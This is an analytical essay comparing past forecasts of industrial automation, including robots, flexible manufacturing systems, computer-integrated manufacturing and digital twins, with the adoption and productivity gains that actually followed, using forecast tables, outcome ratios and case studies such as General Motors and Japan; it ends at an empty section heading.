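# How past forecasts of industrial automation compared with realized productivity

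## What was forecast and how it can be compared with what happened

Industrial automation is the use of machines to do factory work with little direct human control. Factories had such machines long before they had computers. *Future Trends in Factory Automation* (Ayres, 1989) gives the example of 1970s car-engine plants, which cut parts on giant linked machines with hundreds of tools working at once. A plant built for eight-cylinder engines could not switch to making six-cylinder ones. Computer control could make factories more flexible, because new instructions would let the same machine do a different job.

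From the 1970s onwards, equipment vendors, market analysts and panels of experts forecast how quickly factories would adopt computer-controlled equipment and how much it would raise their productivity. Ayres, an engineering professor who reviewed the field at the end of the 1980s, judged its market forecasts consistently overoptimistic. But market forecasts predict sales, and a country can buy a lot of equipment without becoming much more productive, or benefit greatly from equipment that sold poorly. Comparing a forecast with what happened therefore requires knowing what it predicted and for which technology.

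### The technologies

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine arm that welds, paints, loads or assembles. General Motors put the first one to work on an assembly line in 1961, at Trenton, New Jersey, where it unloaded a die-casting press, according to The Henry Ford's museum catalogue entry *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. Two decades later, staff of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology, watched a welder program a robot at a shoe-machinery plant in Massachusetts, as described in *Programmable Automation Technologies* (1984). He clamped steel bars to a sheet, used a hand-held panel to steer the arm to the start and end of each weld, and pressed a button to store each point. The arm then repeated the dozen or so welds on every identical frame. It had no sensors, so if a frame was half an inch out of place,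 the robot would leave a useless blob of metal where the joint should have been. Ayres dated the first of two bursts of enthusiasm for robots to about 1974, when some 1,100 were in service. Disappointment followed, but by 1983 and 1984 vendors again expected sales to rise steeply.

A flexible manufacturing system (FMS) links several computer-controlled machine tools with automatic parts handling so they can make different parts without retooling. Engineers first tried the idea around 1967. One Midwestern tractor maker ordered such a system in 1978 and had it fully running in 1981. Chain-driven carts carried transmission and clutch housings among twelve machining centres, a supervising computer sent each part to the shortest queue, and about a dozen people ran the day shift. Adoption boomed in the first half of the 1980s, and Ayres reported 46 systems in the United States at the start of 1985,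 up from four ten years earlier.

Computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) was a larger ambition to link design, planning, machining and management through shared computer data, so that a designer's drawing could be turned into cutting instructions without anyone re-entering it. Joseph Harrington popularised the term in a 1974 book, and some people in that decade hoped for "intelligent factories" before 1980. The main wave came in the mid-1980s, when General Electric had ambitious plans to integrate its locomotive plant at Erie and Boeing was well on the way to a common database for design and manufacturing. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that nobody could yet buy CIM as a product, because it was an approach to organising a factory.

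Expert systems are programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. Their developers interviewed the specialists, often over several years, and wrote down hundreds of rules about what to look for and how to weigh it. Carnegie-Mellon University and the computer maker Digital Equipment built an early industrial example, XCON, to help configure complex computer systems. Another, at General Electric, guided mechanics through locomotive repairs but needed major changes to work on a different make of locomotive. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment described commercial use as only beginning. It warned of a backlash, because artificial intelligence had already been through two or more cycles of high hopes and lost interest.

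The digital twin, the most recent of the five technologies, is a software model of a particular physical object or process, updated with data from it. Gartner (2019), a research and advisory firm, gave the example of a power plant in which each valve, pump and generator has its own twin, and a composite twin uses all of them to analyse the whole operation. This wave dates from the late 2010s, when cheap connected sensors (the "Internet of Things", or IoT) made it easier to collect the data that twins need.

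### Five things a forecast can be about

Forecasts of these technologies predict five kinds of outcome: money spent, units installed, the share of firms adopting, the gain to each adopter, and the effect on national productivity. Writers on automation easily confuse these, usually by treating a forecast of an earlier item on the list as a forecast of a later one.

Market analysts made their forecasts in dollars because their clients sold equipment. *Programmable Automation Industries* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1984), another chapter of the same study, reported that analysts in 1984 expected the combined American market for robots, computer-aided design, machine tools and related equipment to grow from under $5 billion a year to between $20 billion and $30 billion by 1990. Yet the consulting firm Arthur D. Little had already put the 1982 market at more than $24 billion. Its total included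 $11.5 billion of "computing technology" and $6.1 billion of materials-handling equipment, some of which was probably not programmable. By that definition, the 1982 market was already within the range forecast for 1990. Dollar figures also combine quantity with price. Ayres expected a computer-aided design system in 1995 to cost about a fifth of its 1987 price, in which case buyers would have to buy about five times as many systems to keep spending level.

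Counting machines avoids the price problem but creates another, because annual sales and the installed stock are different measures of the industry's size. In a 1983 projection that the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted, the firm Tech Tran expected Americans to buy 19,200 robots in 1990 and to own 69,200. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) now reports just over 600,000 robots installed worldwide during 2025 and a stock of 5 million. The IFR valued installations at a record $16.7 billion in its *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026).

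The adoption rate is the share of firms or plants that use a technology at all, however little they use it. Gartner predicted that by 2022 more than two-thirds of companies with IoT projects would have at least one digital twin in production, so a company with a single twin of one pump would count. In a survey Gartner published in February 2019, 13 percent of organisations with IoT projects already used digital twins, and 62 percent were setting them up or planned to. The headline figure of 75 percent combined the two groups.

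Intensity of use is the share of a firm's work in which it uses a technology, and keeps using it, after adopting it. Simple counts can overstate or understate this share. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, made up only 4.7 percent of American metalworking machine tools in 1983. Yet some industry experts thought they made as many as half of all machine-shop parts, because firms ran the new machines hard and kept old ones that sat idle.

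The gain per adopter is hard to pin down because labour and costs can fall by different amounts. At a plant in Augsburg that made sections of the Tornado fighter, one observer found that a flexible manufacturing system (FMS) needed 52.6 percent fewer people than stand-alone numerically controlled machines would have needed for the same job. Total annual costs fell by 24 percent, less than half the labour reduction, so using the labour figure as the plant's gain would overstate it.

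National productivity is the measure least directly connected to vendors' sales of automation equipment. The vendors were small relative to the whole economy, so most of any benefit had to come through their customers, in cheaper or better tractors, aircraft and appliances.

### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth in output that more labour, capital or other measured inputs do not explain. With labour and capital as the only inputs, statisticians estimate it roughly as

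TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital).

Suppose that output grows by 3 percent in a year, hours by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent, and that labour receives 65 percent of income and capital 35 percent. Labour productivity grows by about 2 percent. Total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 3 − 0.65 − 1.40 = 0.95 percent. The other 1.05 points of labour productivity growth came from giving each worker more equipment. Because that equipment costs money, automation can raise output per hour even where it saves little overall. A forecast of "higher productivity" that doesn't name the measure could therefore refer to either labour productivity or TFP.

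### From one plant to the whole economy

A simple chain connects the saving in a factory with the national figure:

national gain = s × a × u × g

The saving from a technology, as a share of everything the economy spends on production, is s × a × u × g. Here s is the share of that spending that goes on work the technology could do, a is the fraction of that work that adopters account for, u is the fraction of their part in which they use the technology, and g is the fraction of the cost they save where they use it, net of what the technology costs them. The numbers below are invented.

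| Factor | Modest case | Enthusiast's case |
|---|---|---|
| s, share of the economy's costs exposed | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| a, adoption rate | 0.5 | 1 |
| u, intensity of use | 0.4 | 1 |
| g, net cost saving where used | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **National gain, in total** | **0.3%** | **4.5%** |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of fifteen, although the forecasters agree about which work is exposed and none of their individual estimates is absurd. The enthusiast's estimates are too high by a factor of 2 for adoption, 2.5 for use and 3 for the saving, and these errors multiply. Both forecasts are totals rather than annual rates. Spread over fifteen years, the modest forecast adds about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is too little to detect in national statistics, and the enthusiast's adds 0.3 points.

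Each factor can be misestimated in a different way. For s, promoters of flexible automation often cited a figure that 75 percent of American metal parts came from batch production, the kind best suited to it. M. E. Merchant, whose writings had spread the number, told the Office of Technology Assessment that he had lost track of the original reference. Ayres, measuring by value added across all manufacturing, split 1977 output about equally between batch and mass production. Because g is a net figure, it has to account for engineering costs as well as the price of the robot. Ayres noted that engineering a new robot application could cost up to twice as much as the robot, so a $50,000 arm might mean a $150,000 investment. Finally, a should be a share of costs, but surveys mostly count firms. If large firms adopt first, as they did with numerically controlled tools, a count of firms understates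 how much work the adopters do.

Even with accurate inputs, the formula is only a first approximation, and it works best for small changes. A large saving lowers prices, which changes what people buy and therefore the cost shares used in the calculation. The formula also treats its factors as independent, which they probably are not. Plants with the most to gain tend to adopt early, so their savings overstate what later adopters will get, and some were better run to begin with (a selection effect). The formula can also understate gains because it omits new products, better quality and the benefits of linking machines together, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought were much greater than the benefits of using each tool alone. Displaced workers add to national output only if they find other productive work. The formula also ignores timing. A flexible manufacturing system took several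 years to plan, and firms pay for training and reorganisation before they see a return, which can make measured productivity stall before it rises (the productivity J-curve).

Still, the chain is good enough to locate an error in a forecast. If robot sales matched the forecast but national productivity did not, the error is somewhere in u, g or s.

### Scoring a forecast

We can compare a forecast with what happened using two numbers, the outcome ratio and the delay. The outcome ratio is the measured outcome divided by the forecast. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, and a ratio below 1 means it was too high. The delay is the number of years between the date a level was forecast to be reached and the date it was reached.

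The IFR expected factories to install 575,000 robots in 2025, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026), and they installed more than 600,000, so the ratio of actual to forecast installations was at least 1.04. The forecast was good, but it was also easy to make because the IFR published it in late September 2025, when most of the year was over.

The ratio and the delay can give quite different impressions of the same miss. Tech Tran projected that the stock of American robots would grow by nearly 40 percent a year towards the end of its forecast, from 36,300 in 1988 to 50,000 in 1989 and 69,200 in 1990. If the real stock had followed that path exactly two years late, the outcome ratio for 1990 would have been 0.52, which sounds much worse than a two-year delay. When growth is slow, the delay can sound worse than the ratio, because a shortfall of a few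 percent can take a decade to make up.

A forecast can be compared with what happened only if it has a date, a quantity and a definition. In 1984, many people in industry held that computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) was inevitably the future of manufacturing, but they gave no date, so nobody can judge whether it arrived late. The forecast of "intelligent factories" by 1980 had a date, but nobody could score it without knowing how many factories were meant and what counted as intelligent.

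Definitions cause the most trouble, because differences between them are easy to miss until someone counts. The Japanese robot association accepted almost any machine that manipulates objects as a robot, while its American counterpart required one that users could reprogram for different tasks. France had 993 robots at the end of 1982, or about ten times as many counting its 9,000 simpler "variable sequenced manipulators". UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, found that authorities used "FMS" to mean several different things. One expert of the period would have required an FMS to make at least 20 to 25 different parts, which would have excluded the tractor maker's system, designed for nine. The market-research firm INPUT acknowledged in the abstract of its CIM sales forecast, *Computer Integrated Manufacturing Markets, 1986-1991* (1986), that the concept "means different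 things to different people".

Better statistics did not solve the problem. Gartner (2018) defined a digital twin as a virtual counterpart of a real object, and a year later as a software design pattern that represents one. The survey it published in March 2018 covered 202 respondents in four countries, and the one it published in February 2019 covered 599 in six. The rise from 48 percent "using or planning to use" twins to 75 percent is not a reliable measure of growth in adoption, because the samples and wording differed and the figures count intentions as well as use.

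## Robots and automatic factories: numbers forecast and numbers installed

In the early 1970s CIRP, an international body of production engineers, ran a Delphi survey, in which experts see the group's earlier answers before replying again. The experts agreed well on 94 predictions, 24 of which pointed to computer-run automatic factories well before the end of the century. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, quotes the three that M. E. Merchant of the machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron chose as a summary. By 1980 manufacturers would widely use software that automated and optimised every step in making a part. By 1985 a central computer would run complete plants. By 1990 more than half of newly built machine tools would be part of larger systems with automatic handling between machines and central computer control.

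### Factories run by a central computer

In 1985 most American manufacturers could not get their machines to exchange data or take orders from one computer. INPUT's *Computer Integrated Manufacturing Markets* (1985) estimated that the factory automation market had been worth $9.2 billion in 1984, with only about 5 percent spent on products for computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM). It listed robots and process control as not yet integrated. According to INPUT, a typical manufacturer might keep its business records on IBM machines, design parts on Digital Equipment computers, collect shop-floor data on Data General ones and run process control on Wang equipment.

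A year later INPUT reported that General Motors had thousands of pieces of automated equipment, only 15 percent of which could communicate. The aerospace company Martin Marietta spent six man-years connecting 22 pieces of equipment in Orlando, and needed 21 software protocols. If large, well-funded firms still had these problems in 1986, the software that the CIRP panel expected everyone to be using by 1980 was not in wide use either. One showpiece plant could arguably satisfy the 1985 prediction, since the panel said only that such plants would be "a reality", but the prediction did not describe ordinary factories.

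Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, put the American stock of numerically controlled machine tools at 73,000 in 1981. If each of Ayres's 46 flexible manufacturing systems (FMS) at the start of 1985 had a dozen machines, like the tractor maker's, together they held about 550, less than 1 percent of that stock. Sales of new systems were growing fast by then, so the share of new tools was higher. But in late 1986 even INPUT, a firm with a very optimistic view of the market, expected spending in 1991 to reach only $2.5 billion on FMS and $7 billion on all metalworking equipment. That is a share of 36 percent, well below the half predicted for 1990, and the price of an FMS includes carts and computers as well as machine tools.

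The panel was also wrong about the kind of computer factories would use. Baudin points out that minicomputers and programmable controllers (small computers that each run one machine or process) were already taking over from mainframes when Merchant was writing. INPUT estimated that American firms spent $600 million on programmable controllers in 1984. Computers spread through factories as many small machines from different vendors, which is a large part of why they were so hard to connect.

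### American robots in 1990

Forecasts about robots are easier to check than forecasts about automatic factories, because people counted robots. Hunt and Hunt, researchers at the W. E. Upjohn Institute in Michigan, estimated that American factories had 6,800 to 7,000 robots at the end of 1982, and collected forecasts for 1990. The forecasters included the industry's trade association, the Robot Institute of America; Joseph Engelberger, president of the leading robot maker, Unimation; Laura Conigliaro, an investment analyst who wrote a newsletter on the industry; Paul Aron of the Japanese brokerage Daiwa Securities; and a University of Michigan Delphi panel drawn mostly from companies that used robots. Hunt and Hunt added their own range, which was the most cautious forecast.

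The Associated Press reported 37,000 American robots in September 1991 (*U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*, Los Angeles Times). The trade association later estimated 53,000 (*Record robot sales*, WardsAuto, 1995), and then about 158,000 just after the end of 2005 (*Robotics industry had a record 2005*, Assembly). The delays in the table are calculated from these two later estimates, assuming steady growth between them. Real growth was uneven, so the middle delays could be off by a year or two.

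| Forecaster | Robots in the US, 1990 | Outcome ratio | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, low end | 50,000 | 0.74 | 3–4 |
| Tech Tran | 69,200 | 0.53 | about 7 |
| Trade association, low end | 75,000 | 0.49 | about 7 |
| Aron | 94,000–95,000 | 0.39 | about 10 |
| Trade association and Hunt and Hunt, high end | 100,000 | 0.37 | about 10 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 0.30 | about 12 |
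| Engelberger; Michigan Delphi panel | 150,000 | 0.25 | 14–15 |

Every forecast was too high, and the middle forecast was about two and a half times the number installed. This comparison is only as reliable as the count of 37,000 installed robots. The count covers the same territory as the forecasts and probably uses the same definition of a robot, because the Associated Press drew on the trade association whose definition Hunt and Hunt had used. The year is less certain, since the reporter gave no date for the count. If it described the end of 1989, another year's purchases would bring the 1990 figure to perhaps 42,000, raising the best ratio in the table from 0.74 to 0.84 and the worst from 0.25 to 0.28.

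Shipments give a rough check. The trade association reported 20,625 robots shipped from 1983 to 1986, according to *Robots* (1987), a newsletter of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Adding these to the 1982 stock of 7,000 gives about 27,600 at the end of 1986, ignoring exports and scrapped machines. A stock of 37,000 four years later therefore implies a net gain of only about 2,300 a year, although the industry had shipped more than 6,000 in each of 1985 and 1986. Orders did fall to about that level in the third quarter of 1989, when American suppliers took orders for just 672 robots, a rate of about 2,700 a year, according to the *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* by BXA, the Commerce Department's export bureau.

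The stock of robots grew from 7,000 at the end of 1982 to 37,000 at the end of 1990, or about 23 percent a year. The rate is 27 percent if the count of 37,000 dates from the end of 1989, and 21 percent if it dates from September 1991. Hunt and Hunt had expected 30 to 40 percent. They showed that raising the assumed rate from 30 to 40 percent increased the projected 1990 stock from 55,470 to 100,354.

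Hunt and Hunt's first chapter contained a better guide than their forecast. To temper the excitement about robots, they gave growth rates for two earlier technologies in the United States. The number of digital computers had grown by about 26 percent a year from 1961 to 1979, and the number of numerically controlled machine tools by about 15 percent a year from 1965 to 1981. Applied to 7,000 robots, those rates give about 44,000 and 21,000 for 1990, and the actual number was between the two. Hunt and Hunt remarked that others were implying far faster growth for robots than for the most important innovation of the previous two decades, but their own forecast also implied faster growth than that.

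Forecasts of annual robot sales were further off than forecasts of the number of robots in use. The forecasts that Hunt and Hunt collected put U.S. purchases in 1990 at between 21,575 and 40,000 robots. Orders in the third quarter of that year came to 1,236, an annual rate of about 4,900, which gives an outcome ratio between 0.12 and 0.23. In dollars, Time magazine recalled predictions of as much as $4 billion in sales by 1990, but manufacturers ordered $517 million worth. U.S. sales had reached only 10,900 robots in 1998, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*. In 2005, a record year, North American companies ordered 18,228, fewer than the lowest of these forecasts for 1990. The number in use came closer to its forecasts because it still included robots that firms had bought in the good years before the forecasts went wrong.

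### The slump and the biggest customer

Robot sales grew very quickly from 1983 to 1985, mostly because carmakers were modernising their plants, and then stopped growing. Sources disagree about 1986. The Chicago Fed's table, based on trade association data, shows shipments level at about 6,200 robots, while Tech Monitor, a computer-industry news service, reported that the same association's sales figures fell from 6,748 robots to 5,713. Estimates of the market's value that year range from $251 million (the Commerce Department) through $275 million (INPUT) and $364 million (Tech Monitor) to $441 million (the Chicago Fed's table). Because the highest estimate is nearly twice the lowest, how accurate a forecast of the robot market looks depends on which measure its author was using.

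General Motors made up about 40 percent of the robot market, according to Tech Monitor. In July 1986 it cancelled $80 million of orders for robots already scheduled for installation, equal to about a fifth of the American industry's annual sales. GMF Robotics, the company's joint venture with the Japanese firm Fanuc, cut its staff from 700 to 500 within a month. The venture lost $90 million in orders from carmakers in all, and its sales reached a low of $103 million in 1987. Most of the large American companies, including IBM, General Electric, Westinghouse and Cincinnati Milacron, did not attend that year's robot exhibition in Chicago.

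The carmakers cited slow sales and a shortage of cash. The Chicago Fed said they were also having trouble getting the new machines to work, and INPUT thought the 1986 tax legislation had reduced spending on factory equipment generally. The Chicago Fed and BXA both partly blamed the robot makers for building machines that were too complicated and too expensive. People in the industry replied that American manufacturers had been too timid about using robots.

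The trade figures partly support the critics of the robot makers. BXA found that shipments of American-made robots fell from $225.5 million in 1984 to $150.6 million in 1989, while imports rose from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. American buyers were evidently willing to buy robots, but increasingly preferred foreign ones. However, shipments and imports together rose only from $314 million to $332 million, and those totals include some robots that went abroad. Better American products might have won back sales from Japan, but it is not clear that they would have produced the growth of 35 percent or more a year required for the forecasts to come true, because the whole market had barely grown in five years.

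The forecasters seem to have been most wrong about who would buy robots. The Michigan Delphi panel expected the entire car industry to take between 22 and 24 percent of shipments in each year from 1981 to 1985, and light manufacturing to take more. General Motors (GM) alone took around 40 percent. The company had planned to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990, and it may not have missed by much. The national count does not list GM's robots separately, but 40 percent of 37,000 is 14,800. This is a crude guess, and probably a high one given the cancelled orders. If it is anywhere near right, all other American firms together had only about 22,000 robots, when a national total of 100,000 would have required them to have 86,000. In the chain from the last section, the error was mainly in the adoption rate outside the car industry.

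General Motors planned to increase its assembly robots from 17 in 1980 to 5,000 in 1990, more than a third of its planned robot total, with three-quarters of them arriving after 1985. Hunt and Hunt noted that robots of the time could not do most assembly tasks consistently at a reasonable cost, and that the plan seemed to depend on better technology or a reorganised factory floor.

After the slump, GMF Robotics, by then called GMFanuc, looked for other customers. It telephoned machine shops and small manufacturers, and raised the non-automotive share of its business from 10–15 percent to 40 percent. It had record sales of $223 million in 1990.

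### Forecasts of spending on integrated manufacturing

In 1985 INPUT expected the market for factory automation to grow by 25 percent a year, from about $9 billion in 1984 to $27.2 billion in 1989. That total included software for computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), which it expected to grow by 62 percent a year to $5.4 billion. It said the forecast could be upset if IBM brought out integrated products sooner than expected, or if the effort to agree on communication standards collapsed and left buyers in "automation paralysis".

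The market soon fell short of the forecast. In December 1986 INPUT put that year's market at $9.07 billion, but growth of 25 percent a year from 1984 would have taken it past $14 billion. Some of the gap may arise because the two editions divide the market differently. Robots are easier to compare because both editions list them separately. INPUT estimated robot spending at $375 million for 1984 and $275 million for 1986, a fall of more than a quarter. Its robot forecast changed little, from $900 million for 1989 in the first edition to $850 million for 1991 in the second, because it offset the lower starting point by raising the expected growth rate from 19 to 25 percent a year. Based on BXA's figures for domestic shipments and imports, the 1989 market was at most $332 million. The outcome ratio for the $900 million forecast was therefore 0.37 at most, which is about as far off as the middling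 forecasts of the robot stock.

### Japan

Japan had 176,000 robots when the Associated Press reported 37,000 in the United States, nearly five times as many although Japan is the smaller country. Some of this gap exists because Japan defined robots more broadly, and the Chicago Fed warned that many of the Japanese machines were less sophisticated than those in American factories. But the gap is still large under a common definition. Ayres and Miller (1981), in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, cited a count by Aron of more than 11,000 Japanese robots that met the American definition at the start of 1981, nearly three times the American number. In 1990 alone, Japanese factories installed more than 60,000 robots, well over the entire American stock.

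The most common explanation is the difference in labour supply. Japan, Sweden and West Germany were short of workers, and even the limited early robots could do jobs that factories could not fill. American manufacturers had plenty of unskilled and semi-skilled workers who cost less than robots. BXA also mentions union resistance and older American machinery that was hard to combine with robots. The Japanese government funded research and offered low-interest loans and tax incentives to firms that bought or leased robots. Japanese makers built simpler, cheaper machines and used their large home market to test them and reduce costs. By 1984 they were exporting 28 percent of their output, up from an average of 4 percent in the late 1970s.

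Japan's experience suggests that the technology alone did not cause the American shortfall. Much the same machines were on sale in both countries, and General Motors' joint venture imported most of its machinery from Japan. American forecasters had a fair idea of what robots could do but overestimated how many employers would find them worth buying at American wages. The number of robots per worker in Japan was also an unreliable guide to future American use.

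The Japanese boom did not last either. Installations peaked in 1990, before the economic slump of the early 1990s. By 1997 more than two-thirds of new robots in Japan were replacing old ones, and in 1998 Japanese factories probably retired more robots than they installed. A forecast that extended Japan's growth of the 1980s through the 1990s would have been too high, as the American forecasts had been a decade earlier.

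### Robot jobs

Forecasts of the jobs robots would create were much less accurate than forecasts of the number of robots. Cetron and O'Toole, two writers on future careers, predicted in 1982 that the United States could have as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. *Newsweek* published an estimate that another 800,000 people would be building robots. Hunt and Hunt thought that about 2,000 people were building them in 1982, and pointed out that 800,000 was more than the whole American motor industry employed.

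BXA counted 1,345 employees at American robot companies in 1989, for an outcome ratio of 0.002. The count omits companies that had already closed or left the business, but there could not plausibly have been enough of them to change the result. Even if each of the 37,000 robots had needed a full-time technician, the ratio for technicians would have been 0.02, and robots are meant to work without a full-time attendant. The problem was visible before 1990, because the most optimistic people in the industry expected 150,000 robots, and 1.5 million technicians would have meant ten for every robot.

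Hunt and Hunt based their job forecasts on their robot forecast, which kept the job numbers reasonable. They expected 50,000 to 100,000 robots to create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs, counting manufacturers, suppliers, engineering firms and users, and to eliminate 100,000 to 200,000. At the same rates, 37,000 robots would have created about 24,000 jobs and eliminated about 74,000. These last two figures are estimates of what probably happened, and they are only as reliable as the assumption that each robot does the work of two people.

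Ayres and Miller looked much further ahead. At Carnegie-Mellon University in 1981, they surveyed companies about which jobs robots could do. The sixteen companies that answered estimated, on average and weighted by firm size, that robots already on the market could do 44 percent of production painters' jobs and 27 percent of welders' jobs. Ayres and Miller extended the answers to all manufacturing and concluded that existing robots could eventually replace about 1 million of the country's 8 million factory operatives, and that robots with simple senses of sight and touch could replace 3 million. They thought this would take at least twenty years. They also thought it "conceivable" that more sophisticated robots would replace almost all operatives by 2025.

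Hunt and Hunt objected at the time that this was theoretical displacement in an indefinite future. The survey covered what robots could do, which corresponds to s in the chain, the share of work exposed to the technology, but not how much of that work firms would give them. At two jobs per robot, the 158,000 robots at work in the United States after 2005 had replaced some 316,000 workers, about a third of the number that Ayres and Miller thought the simple robots of 1981 could replace.

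The suggestion for 2025 did not come true, as American factories still employed millions of production workers that year. Replacing 8 million operatives at two per robot would take 4 million robots, or four-fifths of the 5 million that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts worldwide. Modern robots may each do the work of more than two people, which would reduce the number needed. Factories have also lost jobs for reasons unrelated to robots, so a fall in factory employment would not by itself support the suggestion. Ayres and Miller called the outcome conceivable rather than likely, so it would be unfair to judge their remark as a firm prediction. They also expected the transition to be less dramatic than the effect of computers on office work over the same period.

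## What automation did for productivity inside plants

American manufacturers bought far fewer robots in the 1980s than forecasters expected. The machines may still have worked well for the firms that did buy them, and by 1984 enthusiasts could point to impressive results from real factories. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, had visited five companies that were linking design and production by computer. NASA had asked for the study because it wanted to know how to build a space station on budget. The committee's twelve members included Joseph Harrington, whose book had popularised computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), and M. E. Merchant, who had publicised the forecasts of factories run by a central computer.

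### The gains that leading firms reported

The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Computer Integration of Engineering Design and Production* (1984), gave these ranges for what the companies had achieved:

| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Engineering design cost | 15–30% lower |
| Overall lead time | 30–60% shorter |
| Product quality (yield of acceptable product) | 2–5 times better |
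| Engineers' capability (extent and depth of analysis) | 3–35 times greater |
| Productivity of production operations | 40–70% higher |
| Operating time of capital equipment | 2–3 times longer |
| Work in process | 30–60% lower |
| Personnel costs | 5–20% lower |

One company cut the time between releasing a circuit-board design and delivering the assembled board from 18 weeks to 4. At another site, a flexible manufacturing system (FMS) produced the same output with half the people in machine operation, inspection, purchasing and related jobs.

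The committee chose the five companies (McDonnell Aircraft, Deere, Westinghouse's defence electronics centre, General Motors and Ingersoll Milling Machine) because they were leaders in computer-integrated manufacturing. The figures therefore describe some of the best results in the country, and a forecaster could not reasonably apply them to the average plant. The figures came from the companies themselves, which answered a questionnaire and hosted two-day visits by a few committee members. Much of the information on benefits was proprietary, and the committee had no comparison group of similar firms that had not integrated their computers.

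The ranges are also less dramatic than they look, because the committee said these results took 10 to 20 years of effort. A productivity gain of 40 percent over 20 years is 1.7 percent a year, and 70 percent over 10 years is 5.4 percent a year. Factories without CIM were also becoming more productive during those decades, so only part of even the faster rate was due to computers.

The personnel cost figures are probably the best guide to what the companies saved. If output per production worker rises by 40 to 70 percent, a plant needs 29 to 41 percent fewer production workers for the same output, but the companies reported personnel costs only 5 to 20 percent lower. These figures can both be right because production workers were only part of the payroll, and the committee observed that firms needed many more people to prepare data and supervise computerised equipment. The aircraft plant at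 Augsburg had shown the same pattern.

It is unclear how much of the improvement required computers. The committee credited one firm's shorter lead times and lower inventory largely to better handling of information from start to finish, but added that this handling was "often manual". No company had achieved full integration. One of the five had dropped an all-encompassing plan after the early milestones proved difficult, and several others had settled for more limited goals, according to the report's chapter on obstacles, the National Academies' *Issues That Influence Computer Integration*. Ordinary firms could expect more difficulty than these leaders had.

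### Similar machines, different results

Ramchandran Jaikumar, a professor at Harvard Business School, compared 35 flexible manufacturing systems in the United States with 60 in Japan. The machines were similar, but the two countries' factories used them very differently, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Seiko shows that time is money*. The average American system made 10 different parts, compared with 93 for the average Japanese system. A typical American user introduced one new part a year, compared with 22 for a typical Japanese user. American systems ran at 52 percent of capacity and Japanese systems at 84 percent.

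The difference in running time alone greatly affects whether a system pays for itself. A system running at 84 percent of capacity does about 60 percent more work than an identical one running at 52 percent, so its purchase price per hour of work is nearly 40 percent lower. American firms were also paying for flexibility they used little of, because a manufacturer that wants to make only a few different parts in large numbers can buy simpler dedicated machines. The average American system would not have counted as an FMS under the strict definition, which required it to make at least 20 to 25 different parts.

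Jaikumar blamed management. One heavy-equipment maker in the Midwest ran its system like a mass-production line, using it to make eight parts a year and discouraging workers from changing anything. The system still raised productivity because switching between parts took less time than before. At a Seiko watch plant in Japan, 150 robots could make 3,000 different watches and took about 15 seconds to switch between models. The plant's 40 workers were engineers who spent their time introducing new models, three a day.

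This pair of plants doesn't prove much because watches and heavy equipment are so different. Jaikumar's averages are better evidence, although Japanese systems may have made more kinds of parts partly because their owners sold more kinds of products. The gap in running time is harder to explain that way.

*Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992), a study of car plants, suggests how the gap could arise. It compared traditional mass production with "lean" production, the system that Toyota pioneered. A lean plant keeps few spare parts and little repair space, so that problems show up quickly, and trains its workers to find the causes. In a traditional plant, specialists or the vendor install a new machine and get it working, then take what they have learned to the next customer. Lean plants often give this job to the workers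 who will run the machine, and these workers go on adjusting it for years, a practice Japanese plants called "giving wisdom to the machine".

Changing the dies in a stamping press once took several hours, and at some plants it still did when MacDuffie and Krafcik were writing. By then, most Japanese plants and a growing number of American ones had cut the time to less than ten minutes, often without much new equipment. A press that takes ten minutes to change can make small batches of many parts, while the same press has to make large batches or stand idle if the change takes four hours.

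In the chain from plant to nation, Jaikumar's study is mainly about u, the intensity of use. A forecaster who knew exactly how many systems American firms would buy could still have overestimated the benefit, because each system did much less than it could have.

### What General Motors spent

General Motors (GM), the American robot makers' biggest customer, was also one of the five companies the National Research Council identified as leaders. Roger Smith, its chairman from 1981, hoped to match Japanese costs by replacing workers with machines. Estimates of the programme's cost range from $40 billion to $90 billion, mainly because they cover different periods.

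*GM Centennial* (Weber, 2008) gives $40 billion for the capital spending programme that built GM's new plants of the 1980s. That is close to what GM had spent by 1986, when its finance chief, F. Alan Smith, said the company had spent $45 billion on its automotive business since 1980 and planned to spend another $34.7 billion from 1986 through 1989 (quoted in the Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*). Smith's two amounts add up to $79.7 billion, though both may include part of 1986. Figures of about $90 billion make sense as a total for the decade if GM exceeded its plan or if the total includes companies it bought.

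All of these totals include much more than robots. GM planned to have 14,000 robots by 1990. At $150,000 each, Ayres's example of a robot's full cost including engineering, they would have cost $2.1 billion, or about 5 percent of the $45 billion total and 2 percent of the $90 billion total. The Tuck School of Business case study classifies most of the money as factory automation, including $25 billion from 1983 to 1985 for "new technology and automation", but this must be a very broad category. GM was also building entire assembly plants, expanding in Europe and buying machining systems and automated carts.

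F. Alan Smith pointed out that $34.7 billion would have been enough to buy both Toyota and Nissan at their market values. By 1986 GM had become the industry's high-cost producer. It made 11.7 cars per employee, against 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. That comparison exaggerates GM's inefficiency because GM made most of its own parts, while Toyota bought many more from suppliers whose workers aren't counted. GM's internal reports are more damaging because they indicated that the Japanese cost advantage had not shrunk between 1981 and 1985, even though GM had spent many billions of dollars in that time.

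### Hamtramck and Saginaw

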